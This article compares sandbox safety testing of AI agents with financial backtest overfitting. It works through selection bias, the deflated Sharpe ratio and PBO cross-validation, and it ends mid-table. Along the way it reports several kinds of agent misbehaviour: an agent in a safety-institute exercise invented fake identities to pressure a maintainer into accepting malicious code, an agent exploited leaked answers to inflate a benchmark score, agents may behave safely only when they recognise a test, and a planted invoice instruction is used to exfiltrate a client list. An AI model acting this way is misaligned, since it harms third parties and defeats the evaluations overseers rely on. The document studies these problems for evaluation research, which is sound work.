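# Do sandbox tests of AI agents overstate how safe they are in use? Lessons from backtest overfitting

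## What a sandbox test and a backtest have in common

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a terminal or an email account, over many steps. A mistaken action can delete a file or send a message to a stranger, so developers usually test an agent in a sandbox before release. A sandbox is an isolated or simulated environment where the agent's actions have no real effect. Developers release the agents that pass, but how well a pass predicts behaviour after release is disputed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. As the post describes it, this conclusion doesn't specify whether the tests tend to overstate or understate how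 safe agents are.

Quantitative finance has an older version of this problem. Trading firms choose strategies by backtesting them, which means simulating them on past market data, and a strategy that looks excellent in a backtest may do much worse with real money. Statisticians have closely studied one cause, overfitting, and developed corrections for it. Whether those corrections help with AI agents depends on how similar sandbox tests are to backtests.

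### An office agent and 200 scenarios

Suppose a company sells an office agent that reads and sends email for an employee and opens, edits and shares files. The company releases a configuration, which is one model checkpoint (a saved version of the trained model) together with its written instructions, tools and safeguards, such as a filter that blocks messages to unknown addresses. Changing any of these makes a new configuration, which may behave differently.

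The company builds a mock office with invented staff and documents, and writes 200 scenarios for it. A scenario is one test case with a rule for judging whether the agent behaved acceptably. In one, an employee asks for a summary of the quarter's invoices, and one invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the client list to an outside address. The agent fails if the client list leaves the company and passes otherwise, even if the summary is poor. Running a configuration through all 200 scenarios and scoring it is one trial. The company tries 20 configurations and releases the one with the best score, 190 passes out of 200.

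Real test suites look much like this. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 180 attacks apiece in simulated banking, law and consulting workplaces, each with 115 to 328 files plus email, calendar and chat. Fixed rules decided most of the verdicts. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the 12 on its office work but still carried out the attacker's aim in 33% of runs, so a correct report is weak evidence about what else the agent did while producing it. For attacks that used planted text, the study also recorded whether the agent ever came across it, because an agent that never opens the poisoned invoice passes without showing how it would have reacted.

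### Why the office is a mock-up

The harms that a safety test looks for must not occur during the test. A company cannot responsibly test whether its agent leaks client lists by giving it a real list and exposing it to a real thief. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives the same reason for sandboxing in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which sorts isolation into three kinds: limits on the agent's tools, protection of the host computer, and control of the network.

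AISI has since run a test with one of those barriers open, a hacking exercise of 122 runs in July 2026 with internet access deliberately enabled and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

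AISI left the connection open because a real attacker would have one. Closing it removes the danger, but also removes something the agent would meet in real use. The need to contain the agent is therefore one reason sandbox results may not carry over.

### A trading rule on old prices

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. Backtests are attractive because they let researchers judge a strategy's risks and rewards before committing funds, according to *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014). *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), a companion paper by the same four researchers, uses the simple example of a trader who holds a share whenever its average price over a short recent window is above its average over a longer one. To backtest this rule with windows of 10 and 50 days, a researcher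 might take 1,000 days of old prices, apply the rule to each day and record the profit or loss.

The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns. In annual terms it is

SR = (μ / σ) × √q

where μ is the average excess return per period, σ is the standard deviation of those returns and q is the number of periods in a year. A rule that earns 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05. With 250 trading days in a year, the annual figure is about 0.8.

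Instead of using only windows of 10 and 50 days, the researcher can try hundreds of pairs on the same 1,000 days and keep the pair with the highest Sharpe ratio. Those days are then in-sample data, because the researcher used them to make the choice. Prices from the following year, which played no part in the choice, are out-of-sample. Bailey and colleagues use "in-sample" for the data used to select among the alternatives, not the data used to fit the model inside each one. For the office agent, the in-sample data are therefore the 200 scenarios the company used to pick its winner, not the text on which the model was trained.

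### Matching the parts

In both backtesting and sandbox testing, people try many candidates on a limited record, keep the best one and use it where mistakes have real consequences. A trading strategy corresponds to an agent configuration, and choosing the strategy's window lengths corresponds to choosing the agent's instructions and safeguards. Each trading day corresponds to a scenario, and the Sharpe ratio over 1,000 days to the pass rate over 200 scenarios. Live trading corresponds to deployment, where the agent works with real mail and files.

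Sandbox tests and backtests differ in some ways. A trading strategy can earn back a loss, and its Sharpe ratio averages good days with bad ones, but a client list leaked by an agent stays leaked however many clean runs follow. The company can write new test scenarios whenever it likes, while a trader who wants another year of prices has to wait a year. The most troublesome difference is that a language model processes everything in its surroundings, including any signs that they are fake, so it may act differently in a test than in use. A moving-average rule does the same arithmetic on old prices as on new ones.

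### False clearance risk

What the company would like to know is how often behaviour that was acceptable in the sandbox turns out unacceptable in live use. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, call this quantity false clearance risk:

P(live failure | sandbox pass)

Measuring it means running the same scenarios in both places and comparing the verdicts one by one. The table uses invented counts to show three ways this comparison might turn out if the company could run it.

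| | Sandbox passes | Of these, fail live | Sandbox failures | Of these, fail live | Pass rate | Same verdict in both | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 190 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 95% | 98% | 1% |
| Case B | 190 | 38 | 10 | 10 | 95% | 81% | 20% |
| Case C | 120 | 0 | 80 | 5 | 60% | 62.5% | 0% |

Cases A and B have the same pass rate, but the false clearance risk is nearly twenty times as high in B as in A. The test in case C is much too strict, since 75 of the 80 sandbox failures would have gone fine in real use. Case C therefore has the lowest agreement between sandbox and live verdicts, even though every sandbox pass would also have gone fine in real use, so the company can't use overall agreement in place of the false clearance risk.

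Bayes' rule shows where the pass rate enters:

P(live failure | sandbox pass) = P(sandbox pass | live failure) × P(live failure) / P(sandbox pass)

The false clearance risk is a fraction whose denominator is the sandbox pass rate. Its numerator is the share of live failures that the sandbox misses (2 of 10 in case A, 38 of 48 in case B) multiplied by the frequency of live failures. The sandbox score includes neither of these. If every sandbox run passes, the denominator is 1 and the risk equals the live failure rate. In a smart-home experiment by Zhan and colleagues, all 240 light commands passed in simulation, and the risk was 17.5% or zero depending on how soon a camera checked the lamp.

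A measured value therefore applies only to the scenarios, the kind of failure and the moment of checking used to measure it. If live tasks resembled the passed scenarios in case A, a risk of 1% would mean about 100 failures in 10,000 tasks. But every scenario in a suite of attacks contains a trap, and most real invoices do not, so the rate of harm in ordinary work could be far lower. It could also be higher if real attackers are more skilled than the people who wrote the scenarios.

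### Four reasons why a pass may not carry over

Reporting the best of several noisy scores as if it were the only one overstates performance, even when the test itself has no flaw. This is selection bias. Suppose each of the company's 20 configurations would pass 92% of such scenarios in the long run. On any 200 scenarios, their scores would scatter by about two percentage points either way, and if the errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would typically score around 95%. The company would release that one and report 190 passes, but on 200 fresh scenarios of the same kind it should expect about 184. The effect can be larger in trading. Bailey and colleagues calculate in *Pseudo-Mathematics* that a researcher who tries only 10 worthless configurations on a year of data should expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.57, when the true value is zero.

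Leakage is information inside a test that the agent or strategy would not have in real use. A backtest leaks if the strategy trades in March on company results published in April. For a coding agent, the leaked information may be the answer. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes 60 trials on a benchmark of software repairs in which the agent could find the finished repair in the project's stored history or over the network. The agent used such shortcuts in 19 trials, and its score rose from 50% to 65%. This score measures skill, not safety, but the office agent could likewise do better on a safety test if it found the grading rules in a folder, or if a poisoned invoice had the word "injection" in its file name.

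A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even without any clue to the right answer. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, a term that also covers a model's stated belief that it is being tested. Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, compare it with a familiar problem in malware analysis, where a program that detects the analyst's sandbox can behave harmlessly until it leaves. They expect similar behaviour in AI agents to make safety assessments too optimistic, though they call the evidence from AI studies so far preliminary. The bias could also run the other way, because an agent that treats a test as a game might behave worse in it than in real use. After its July incident, AISI could not say how far the agent had mistaken the real internet for part of a fictional exercise.

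Finally, live conditions may differ from the test even if the agent has no leaked clue and doesn't suspect it is being tested. Real mailboxes hold more mail, in more languages, with older permissions and stranger attachments than simulated ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this mismatch as a core limitation of simulation and treats it separately from overfitting to test suites. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) works through a case close to the office agent, in which an agent completes many tasks with sandboxed tools and its developer infers that it is safe on real accounts. The paper grades the support for that inference as absent, because the tests provide no evidence that permission checks would restrain the agent on a real account. This grade is a judgement, not an experimental result. The developer can claim only that the agent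 completed the tasks with the powers it had in the sandbox.

The overfitting corrections used in finance address only one of these four, luck in selection. The best known are the deflated Sharpe ratio, which is the probability that a chosen strategy has real merit after allowing for the number of trials, and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), which is how often the in-sample winner ranks below the median out of sample. Bailey and colleagues, who devised the PBO, say that it "does nothing to evaluate the correctness of a backtest". If the simulation assumes the wrong trading costs, or uses data that nobody had at the time, the PBO is calculated from the flawed results without correcting them. It also misses changes in market behaviour that fall outside the data. Bailey and colleagues do not list recognition of the test as a problem, because a moving-average rule cannot detect that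 it is being tested.

The method has this limitation because its only input is the record of scores from the trials. It repeatedly divides that record into two halves and checks whether the winner in one half also does well in the other. If all 200 scenarios take place in the same mock office, with the same implausible company name at the top of every letter, both halves have the same defect, and a configuration that behaves well only when it sees that name will win in both.

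## Why the best of many attempts looks better than it is

Selection bias follows from arithmetic that applies to any noisy score, and anyone who knows how many trials took place can estimate its size.

### Truth plus noise

A configuration's score on a test has two parts:

score = true value + noise

The true value is the rate the configuration would reach over unlimited scenarios of the same kind. The noise comes from the 200 scenarios the company happened to write and from the agent's randomness, since a language model may act differently on two runs of the same task. For a single configuration, the noise averages zero.

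Suppose the company now tries two configurations with the same true value and keeps the one with the higher score, which is higher only by luck. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the larger of two errors averages 0.56 standard deviations above zero. The largest of ten averages 1.54, and the largest of 40 averages 2.16. Another trial can raise the highest score but can't lower it, so the expected maximum keeps rising with more trials even if all the configurations are equally good.

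*Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) gives a medical example. A pill does nothing for headaches, but each trial of it has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that it works. A researcher who changes only the pill's colour, taste or shape, and runs a separate trial for each version, should expect about one version in 20 to look effective. With 20 versions, the chance of at least one false success is 64%.

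In practice, configurations differ in their true pass rates, so part of the winner's lead over the average is real. If the true rates vary about as much as the noise does, that part is roughly half. Trying many configurations is therefore a sensible way to find a better agent.

### The expected maximum

For N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average size of the largest is approximately

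E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability of drawing less than a given value. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the value for a given probability. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96 because 97.5% of draws fall below 1.96. The first term contains the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, so on average one in N draws exceeds it. The second term contains a somewhat higher value.

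Bailey and colleagues derive the formula in *Pseudo-Mathematics* from extreme value theory. As N grows, the maximum of N normal draws, once shifted and rescaled, approaches a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve for largest values with mean γ. The shift is Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and the scale is the gap between the two Φ⁻¹ values. Adding γ times the scale to the shift gives the formula.

The bias in a real score is E[max] times the standard deviation of the noise. For 10 trials the formula puts E[max] at 1.57, slightly above the exact 1.54. It gives 2.53 for 100 trials and 3.86 for 10,000, so going from 100 to 10,000 trials raises the bias by only about half. Much of the bias comes from the first few trials, so even a company that tried only ten versions can't dismiss the problem.

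### Forty configurations that all fail 5% of the time

Suppose the company with the office agent tries 40 configurations, each on 200 scenarios, and each would fail 5% of such scenarios in the long run. Each should then fail about 10 times, and the standard deviation of its observed failure rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.54 percentage points. For N = 40, the formula gives a bias of 2.19 standard deviations. Because a lower failure rate is better, we subtract this bias from the true rate, so the lowest observed rate should be about 5 − 2.19 × 1.54, or 1.6%.

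An exact calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in 200 scenarios. The chance that all 40 configurations fail more than k times is the chance that a single configuration does, raised to the 40th power. Adding these chances for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives an expected minimum of 4.0 failures, or 2.0% of scenarios.

The two answers differ mainly because failures this rare do not follow a bell curve. A normal curve is symmetric and extends below zero, while a count of failures stops at zero and has its long tail on the high side. Very lucky runs are therefore rarer than the curve implies. A configuration with a 5% failure rate fails two or fewer of the 200 scenarios 0.23% of the time, against 0.75% under the matching normal curve. The discrepancy grows as the search gets longer:

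| Configurations tried | True failure rate | Best observed rate, normal formula | Best observed rate, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 40 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 5% | slightly below zero | 0.9% |

A failure rate can't be negative, so the exact calculation is the right one for rare failures. Even then, a manager who trusts the 2.0% would expect 200 failures in 10,000 live tasks that resembled the scenarios, but would get about 500.

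### A clean run as the condition for release

Many companies would not accept even a 2% failure rate for something like leaking a client list, so suppose a company requires a configuration to pass all 200 scenarios. A configuration with a true failure rate of 1% has a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%, of passing them all. If the company builds and tests ten such configurations, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁰, or 76%. The company will therefore probably release a configuration that passed every scenario but has a true failure rate of 1%.

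For a configuration with failure rate p, the probability of a clean run, meaning no failures in n independent scenarios, is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of 200 scenarios therefore bounds the failure rate at about 1.5%, in the sense that if the true rate were any higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

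The bound assumes that the rule for judging each scenario catches every failure, that live tasks resemble the scenarios, and that the scenarios are independent. If the company wrote 20 invoices and made ten trivial variants of each, and the agent treats all ten variants alike, the test has only 20 independent scenarios and the bound is about 14%.

Finally, the bound applies to one configuration chosen in advance. With ten candidates at the gate, the 3 has to become 5.3 to keep the chance that any bad candidate passes without a failure under 5%. This raises the bound for 200 scenarios to 2.6%. If all ten candidates had a 1% failure rate, the company would need about 525 scenarios to keep the chance of at least one clean run to no more than 5%.

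Even for a single configuration, a 3/n bound of 1.5% does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1.5%. That probability also depends on how often the company builds bad configurations. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists the same mistake among five common errors in finance, where people read a p-value as the probability that an investment works.

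### How long a backtest has to be

A trader can ask for a longer record instead of a higher score. For a strategy with no merit, the annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y. Recording daily instead of weekly returns doesn't reduce it. The best of N worthless strategies should therefore show a ratio of about E[max]/√y. Bailey and colleagues solve this for y to get the minimum backtest length in years:

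MinBTL ≈ (E[max] / L)² < 2 × ln(N) / L²

L is the Sharpe ratio that the best strategy would reach on average if every strategy tried were worthless. With L = 1, a researcher can run only 7 independent trials on two years of data, or 45 on five years. With more trials, the researcher should expect the best strategy to have a Sharpe ratio above 1 even if all of them are worthless. The simpler bound on the right is loose, giving 7.6 years instead of five for 45 trials.

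Bailey and colleagues demonstrate the danger with 1,000 days of randomly generated prices, about four years' worth. They tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that assumed only one version had been tried gave a less than 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero, even though the prices contained no pattern.

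They call the minimum backtest length necessary but not sufficient, since a longer backtest can still be overfit. This measure is easy to confuse with the minimum track record length, which, as *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) points out, does not account for the number of strategies tried.

A sandbox test has an equivalent minimum number of scenarios. If each configuration's true failure rate is p, the company needs about E[max]² × p(1 − p) / d² scenarios to keep luck from lowering the winner's measured failure rate by more than d on average. With 40 configurations and a 5% failure rate, limiting that bias to one percentage point requires about 2,300 scenarios, more than eleven times the 200 the company has.

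### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a reported Sharpe ratio for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. The correction has two steps. The first sets the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

The second measures how far the winner exceeds it:

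DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − S × SR + ((K − 1)/4) × SR²) ]

- SR is the winner's observed Sharpe ratio per period (per day or per month, not per year).
- T is the number of periods.
- S is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when small gains are common and large losses rare.
- K is their kurtosis, which measures how often extreme returns occur. A normal distribution has S = 0 and K = 3.
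- N is the number of independent trials.
- V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those trials.

The square root in the denominator adjusts the standard error. With normal returns it reduces to √(1 + SR²/2), while negative skewness and high kurtosis make it larger. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) compares two funds with the same annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over 24 months. One has normal returns. The other has a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2, so its investors risk occasional heavy losses. With SR₀ set to zero, which makes no allowance for selection, the formula gives 0.98 for the first fund and 0.91 for the second. A third year with the same ratio would raise the second fund's result to 0.95.

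Suppose each fund was the best of ten independent attempts whose results differed only by luck. SR₀ then rises from zero to 0.33 a month, compared with an observed Sharpe ratio of 0.46. The first fund's score falls from 0.98 to 0.72 and the second's from 0.91 to 0.65, both far below the usual standard of 0.95. In this example, the number of trials matters far more than the shape of the returns.

The DSR is a confidence level, which *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2018) defines as one minus the false positive rate. It is not the probability that a strategy has real merit, though people often describe it that way. It is also stricter than its definition implies. The best of ten worthless strategies reaches a DSR of 0.95 only if its Sharpe ratio is at least 3.2 standard errors above zero (1.57 for the expected maximum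 plus 1.64). When the trials are independent and differ only by luck, this happens in about 0.6% of searches, not 5%.

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied the formula to a search run by an AI agent. A language model composed trading strategies one after another, and the system recorded every one it evaluated. After 102 trials, the best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on prices from 2017 to 2021, better than holding the shares. But the threshold had risen to 1.21. Over five years the standard error is about 0.45, so the best strategy was only about one standard error above the threshold, and its DSR was 0.86. On prices from 2022 to 2025, which the search had not used, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18.

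In the same study, by contrast, five shorter searches of 18 trials each all produced strategies that made money in the later period. Their Sharpe ratios were 0.59 to 0.70, yet their DSRs were only 0.15 to 0.29. Holding the shares in equal amounts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over those years, so a rising market may explain much of the profit. But a low DSR shows only that the record is too short to rule out luck after so many attempts, not that the strategy is bad. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), with 545 trials and 139 days of test data, the threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized. Hardly any good strategy could pass, so failing is only weak evidence that a strategy is bad.

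The formula is easy to compute if N and V are known, but they usually aren't. López de Prado and Lewis note that the other four inputs come from the winning strategy's own returns, while N and V depend on the whole research process, which researchers often fail to record or choose to hide. When the trial history is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026), a system for auditing backtests, limits its claims to the strategies in the study. Similarly, a buyer of the office agent can't interpret a report of 196 passes out of 200 without knowing how many configurations the company tried.

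### What carries over to pass and fail

The expected maximum also applies here, with the noise variance p(1 − p)/n in place of V. When failures are rare, the exact binomial is more accurate. A configuration with a true failure rate of 5% has a 2.6% chance of failing four or fewer of 200 scenarios, so if a company tested only that configuration, four failures would be good evidence of a rate below 5%. The best of 40 such configurations has a 66% chance of failing four or fewer. It would have to fail at most one scenario to give equally good evidence. For model leaderboards, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) instead corrects the winning score by resampling.

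The skewness and kurtosis terms are not needed for a pass rate. They matter for a Sharpe ratio because it divides an average by an estimated standard deviation, and rare large losses make that estimate unreliable. A pass-or-fail result has only two values, so the failure rate determines the whole distribution. This simplifies the mathematics, but the score counts a message to the wrong colleague and a leaked client list as one failure each. The finance formula, by contrast, penalises a record with rare large losses. The company therefore has to count severe failures separately, and because they are rarer, it needs more scenarios to bound their rate.

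Finance also has a natural starting assumption, which is that a strategy has no merit and its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Safety testing has no equivalent, so someone has to decide what failure rate would be unacceptable, perhaps 5% for clumsy emails and 0.01% for leaks, and then check whether an agent with that failure rate could have matched the winner's record by luck.

Another result from finance is unlikely to carry over to sandbox tests. In a simulation by Bailey and colleagues with 1,000 random strategies, the in-sample winners averaged zero out of sample. When the simulation also made high values tend to fall back towards a long-run level, the winners averaged less than zero, because the luckiest strategies had the largest gains to reverse. Fresh scenarios don't get harder because the agent was lucky on the old ones, so a winning configuration should fall back to its true rate but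 no further.

### Trials that resemble one another

The analysis so far assumes that trials are independent, but real ones seldom are. Two configurations that differ by one sentence in their instructions will mostly fail the same scenarios, so testing both is only slightly more likely to produce a lucky high score than testing one.

If every pair of configurations has errors with correlation ρ, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Under the normal formula, the best of 40 configurations that each have a true failure rate of 5% would then show about 3.3% instead of 1.6%. That is roughly what the company would see from four or five unrelated configurations, and this smaller number is called the effective number of trials. The error that all configurations share remains, however. If the 200 scenarios happen to be easy, all 40 scores will be too good,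 and correcting for selection won't reveal it.

López de Prado and Lewis estimate the effective number of trials by sorting the trials into clusters. They compute the correlation between the returns of every pair of strategies and convert it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), so that similar strategies are close together. An algorithm tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the grouping in which strategies are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in other clusters. The number of clusters replaces N. They then combine each cluster into a single strategy and calculate V from the Sharpe ratios of those combined strategies. In simulations with up to 160 strategies and a known number of groups, the method often recovered the right number. However, the simulated groups were designed to be well separated, and groups of real strategies may not be.

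The choice of N, the number of independent trials, can change the conclusion. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) ran 2,304 backtests on 179 months of data, and clustering reduced them to 9 effective trials. The observed monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.09 and the threshold was 0.11, which gave a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 0.40. Had the study counted all 2,304 backtests as independent, with the same variance, the threshold would have been about 0.25 and the DSR about 0.02. The strategy falls short either way, but its merit is still an open question at a DSR of 0.40, and at 0.02 there is almost no case for it.

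The seasonal rule found in random prices fits this pattern too. Its ratio of 1.27 is about what one would expect from the best of 100 independent trials, whereas the best of 8,800 should have reached 1.9. The 100 is a rough figure because it comes from a single search, but many of the 8,800 rules bought and sold on nearly the same days, so they amounted to fewer independent trials.

A company could cluster its configurations by which scenarios they fail, but with only ten or so failures each, the correlations would be unreliable. Counting every trial is more cautious because it sets the bar too high, though it may reject a configuration that really is safer.

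Similarity between scenarios is a separate problem, because it reduces n instead of N. The counterpart in finance is serial correlation, where one day's return helps predict the next. In both settings, the record contains less information than the same number of independent observations would. The DSR formula has no term for serial correlation, and *Equity Strategy Backtesting* reports a separate adjustment for it.

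### Searches that learn from their results

Developers usually test one configuration, read the failures, change something and test again, rather than writing 40 configurations in advance and testing them all. Each trial therefore depends on the results of earlier ones, which violates the independence assumption more seriously than similarity between configurations does.

Counting similar trials as independent makes N too large, so the correction is too large as well. The correction can be too small when engineers learn from the results of each trial. Suppose the first configuration fails 10 of the 200 scenarios and would fail 5% of new ones. An engineer reads the 10 transcripts and adds a line to the instructions for each, such as one forbidding the agent to send files to the address in the poisoned invoice. After ten edits and eleven trials, the agent passes all 200 scenarios. If the lines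 are so specific that they help with nothing else, it still fails 5% of new scenarios. The formula for eleven independent trials gives a best observed failure rate of about 2.5%, while the company sees zero. The 3/n bound would then put the true rate below 1.5%, when it is actually more than three times that.

The formula fails here because it assumes a search that finds good results by chance, and the engineer didn't rely on chance. Bailey and colleagues describe the same practice in trading, where a researcher adds rules to remove trades she knows lost money. Clustering doesn't help, since the eleven configurations are nearly identical and would count as one or two effective trials, which lowers the threshold when it should be higher.

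The engineer might have written better lines, such as an instruction never to obey commands found inside an attachment, which could prevent failures on thousands of future invoices. Both kinds of edit could produce the same perfect score on the original 200 scenarios, and neither the score nor the number of trials would show which kind the engineer had made.

New scenarios would distinguish them, but Bailey and colleagues warn that holding back part of the data protects against overfitting only if a single test takes place. If the engineer reads the failures on the new scenarios and edits the instructions again, those scenarios become in-sample data too.

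## Estimating whether a winning configuration won by luck

A company that has already used all 200 scenarios can still check its scores for signs of luck. It can pick the best configuration on half of the scenarios and see how that configuration ranks on the other half. A configuration that is really better should usually do well on both. The result depends heavily on which scenarios fall in which half, so Bailey and colleagues repeat the check for every possible division into equal halves.

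Bailey and colleagues estimate the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the share of divisions in which the winner on one half ranks below the median on the other. A PBO near zero means that the winner on one half almost always ranks above the median on the other. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's rank on the other half is random, and the PBO averages 50%. Bailey and colleagues describe 5% as the customary limit, above which an investor would reject the strategy.

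### The procedure step by step

Their method is called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV). It has seven steps:

1. Build a score matrix with one row for each trading day or scenario and one column for each of the N trials. Every trial needs a score in every row.
2. Cut the rows into an even number S of equal blocks.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. Four blocks give 6 splits and 16 blocks give 12,870 (the 2014 manuscript misprints this as 12,780).
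4. For each split, treat the chosen blocks as in-sample data and find the trial with the best score on them.
5. Rank all the trials on the remaining blocks, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. Divide the in-sample winner's rank by N + 1 to get its relative rank ω, which lies between 0 and 1.
6. Compute the logit λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is positive if the winner ranks above the median and negative if it ranks below.
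7. The PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

The PBO can be calculated without the logit, since λ ≤ 0 whenever ω ≤ 0.5. Bailey and colleagues use the logit because its spread shows how consistent the winner's rank is from split to split. The method is symmetric in that the two halves are the same size and each is used both to pick the winner and to test it. A fall in the winner's score therefore can't come from measuring it on a smaller sample.

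More blocks give more splits, but each block must be long enough to preserve patterns such as quarterly cycles in prices. Bailey and colleagues consider 16 blocks reasonable in most cases. They also recommend well over ten trials for judging whether the PBO is below 10%, because with few trials the relative rank can take only a few values. In each split, the winner is chosen on only half of the data, so with 200 scenarios the PBO describes a choice made on 100. To study a choice made on 200, the company would need 400.

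The method works on any score matrix, regardless of what produced the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) applied it to trading agents that learn from data, with one column for each combination of training settings.

### Three configurations in four blocks

Suppose the company tests three configurations of its office agent, X, Y and Z, on four blocks of 50 scenarios. The entries are numbers of failures, so lower is better.

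| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Four blocks can be split in half in six ways:

| In-sample blocks | Failures in sample (X, Y, Z) | Winner | Failures out of sample (X, Y, Z) | Winner's place | ω | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3, 11, 6 | X | 12, 4, 6 | Last | 0.25 | −1.10 |
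| 1 and 3 | 7, 7, 6 | Z | 8, 8, 6 | First | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 1 and 4 | 7, 7, 6 | Z | 8, 8, 6 | First | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 8, 8, 6 | Z | 7, 7, 6 | First | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 2 and 4 | 8, 8, 6 | Z | 7, 7, 6 | First | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 3 and 4 | 12, 4, 6 | Y | 3, 11, 6 | Last | 0.25 | −1.10 |

The winner comes last in two of the six splits, so the PBO is 2/6, or 33%.

X and Y have the same total number of failures, but X does well on blocks 1 and 2 and badly on blocks 3 and 4, while Y does the reverse. A company that had written only the first two blocks would have released X with a failure rate of 3%, and X would then have failed 12% of the scenarios in the other two. Z never has the best score on a single block, but it is first or second in every half. The PBO of 33% therefore describes the practice of choosing a winner on 100 scenarios, not the probability that Z is a bad choice.

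Whether X was lucky on the first two blocks depends on what the blocks contain. If the company assigned scenarios to blocks at random, the difference between 3 and 12 failures could be chance. A random split of 15 failures is at least that uneven about 3% of the time, and since four blocks can be divided into halves in three ways, the chance that at least one of those splits is that uneven is a little under 10%. But if blocks 1 and 2 hold poisoned invoices and blocks 3 and 4 hold calendar invitations, X may handle invoices well and invitations badly. The company could then fix how X handles invitations, or use X only for invoices.

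In a backtest the blocks are consecutive periods, but scenarios have no natural order, so the company has to decide how to group them. Random blocks help detect luck, while grouping scenarios by type helps detect a configuration that does well only on certain types. The difference between types can be large. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, the rate of unsafe actions was 10.4 percentage points higher on tasks that involved several services. Either way, near-copies of a scenario should go in the same block. If the company spreads ten variants of one invoice over all the blocks, every half contains some of them, and a configuration that does well only because it handles that invoice will look consistent.

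The agent's own randomness adds noise to the matrix. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that results varied on 18% of them for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. Averaging several runs of each scenario reduces this noise. *ClawsBench* settled on five runs per task after a pilot with 30, in which scores from one set of five runs agreed well with scores from another. Because both sets covered the same tasks, the comparison measured only the noise from rerunning them, whereas CSCV also accounts for luck in which scenarios the company wrote.

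### Tests on artificial data

Bailey and colleagues tested the method on random returns. They created 100 trials of 1,000 daily observations each, then shifted and rescaled every trial to give it an exact annual Sharpe ratio over the whole record. This ratio was 0 for 99 of the trials and 0, 1 or 2 for the last one. They then repeated the test with twice as many trials and with twice as many observations.

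| Sharpe ratio of the last trial | PBO, 100 trials and 1,000 observations | PBO, 200 trials and 1,000 observations | PBO, 100 trials and 2,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
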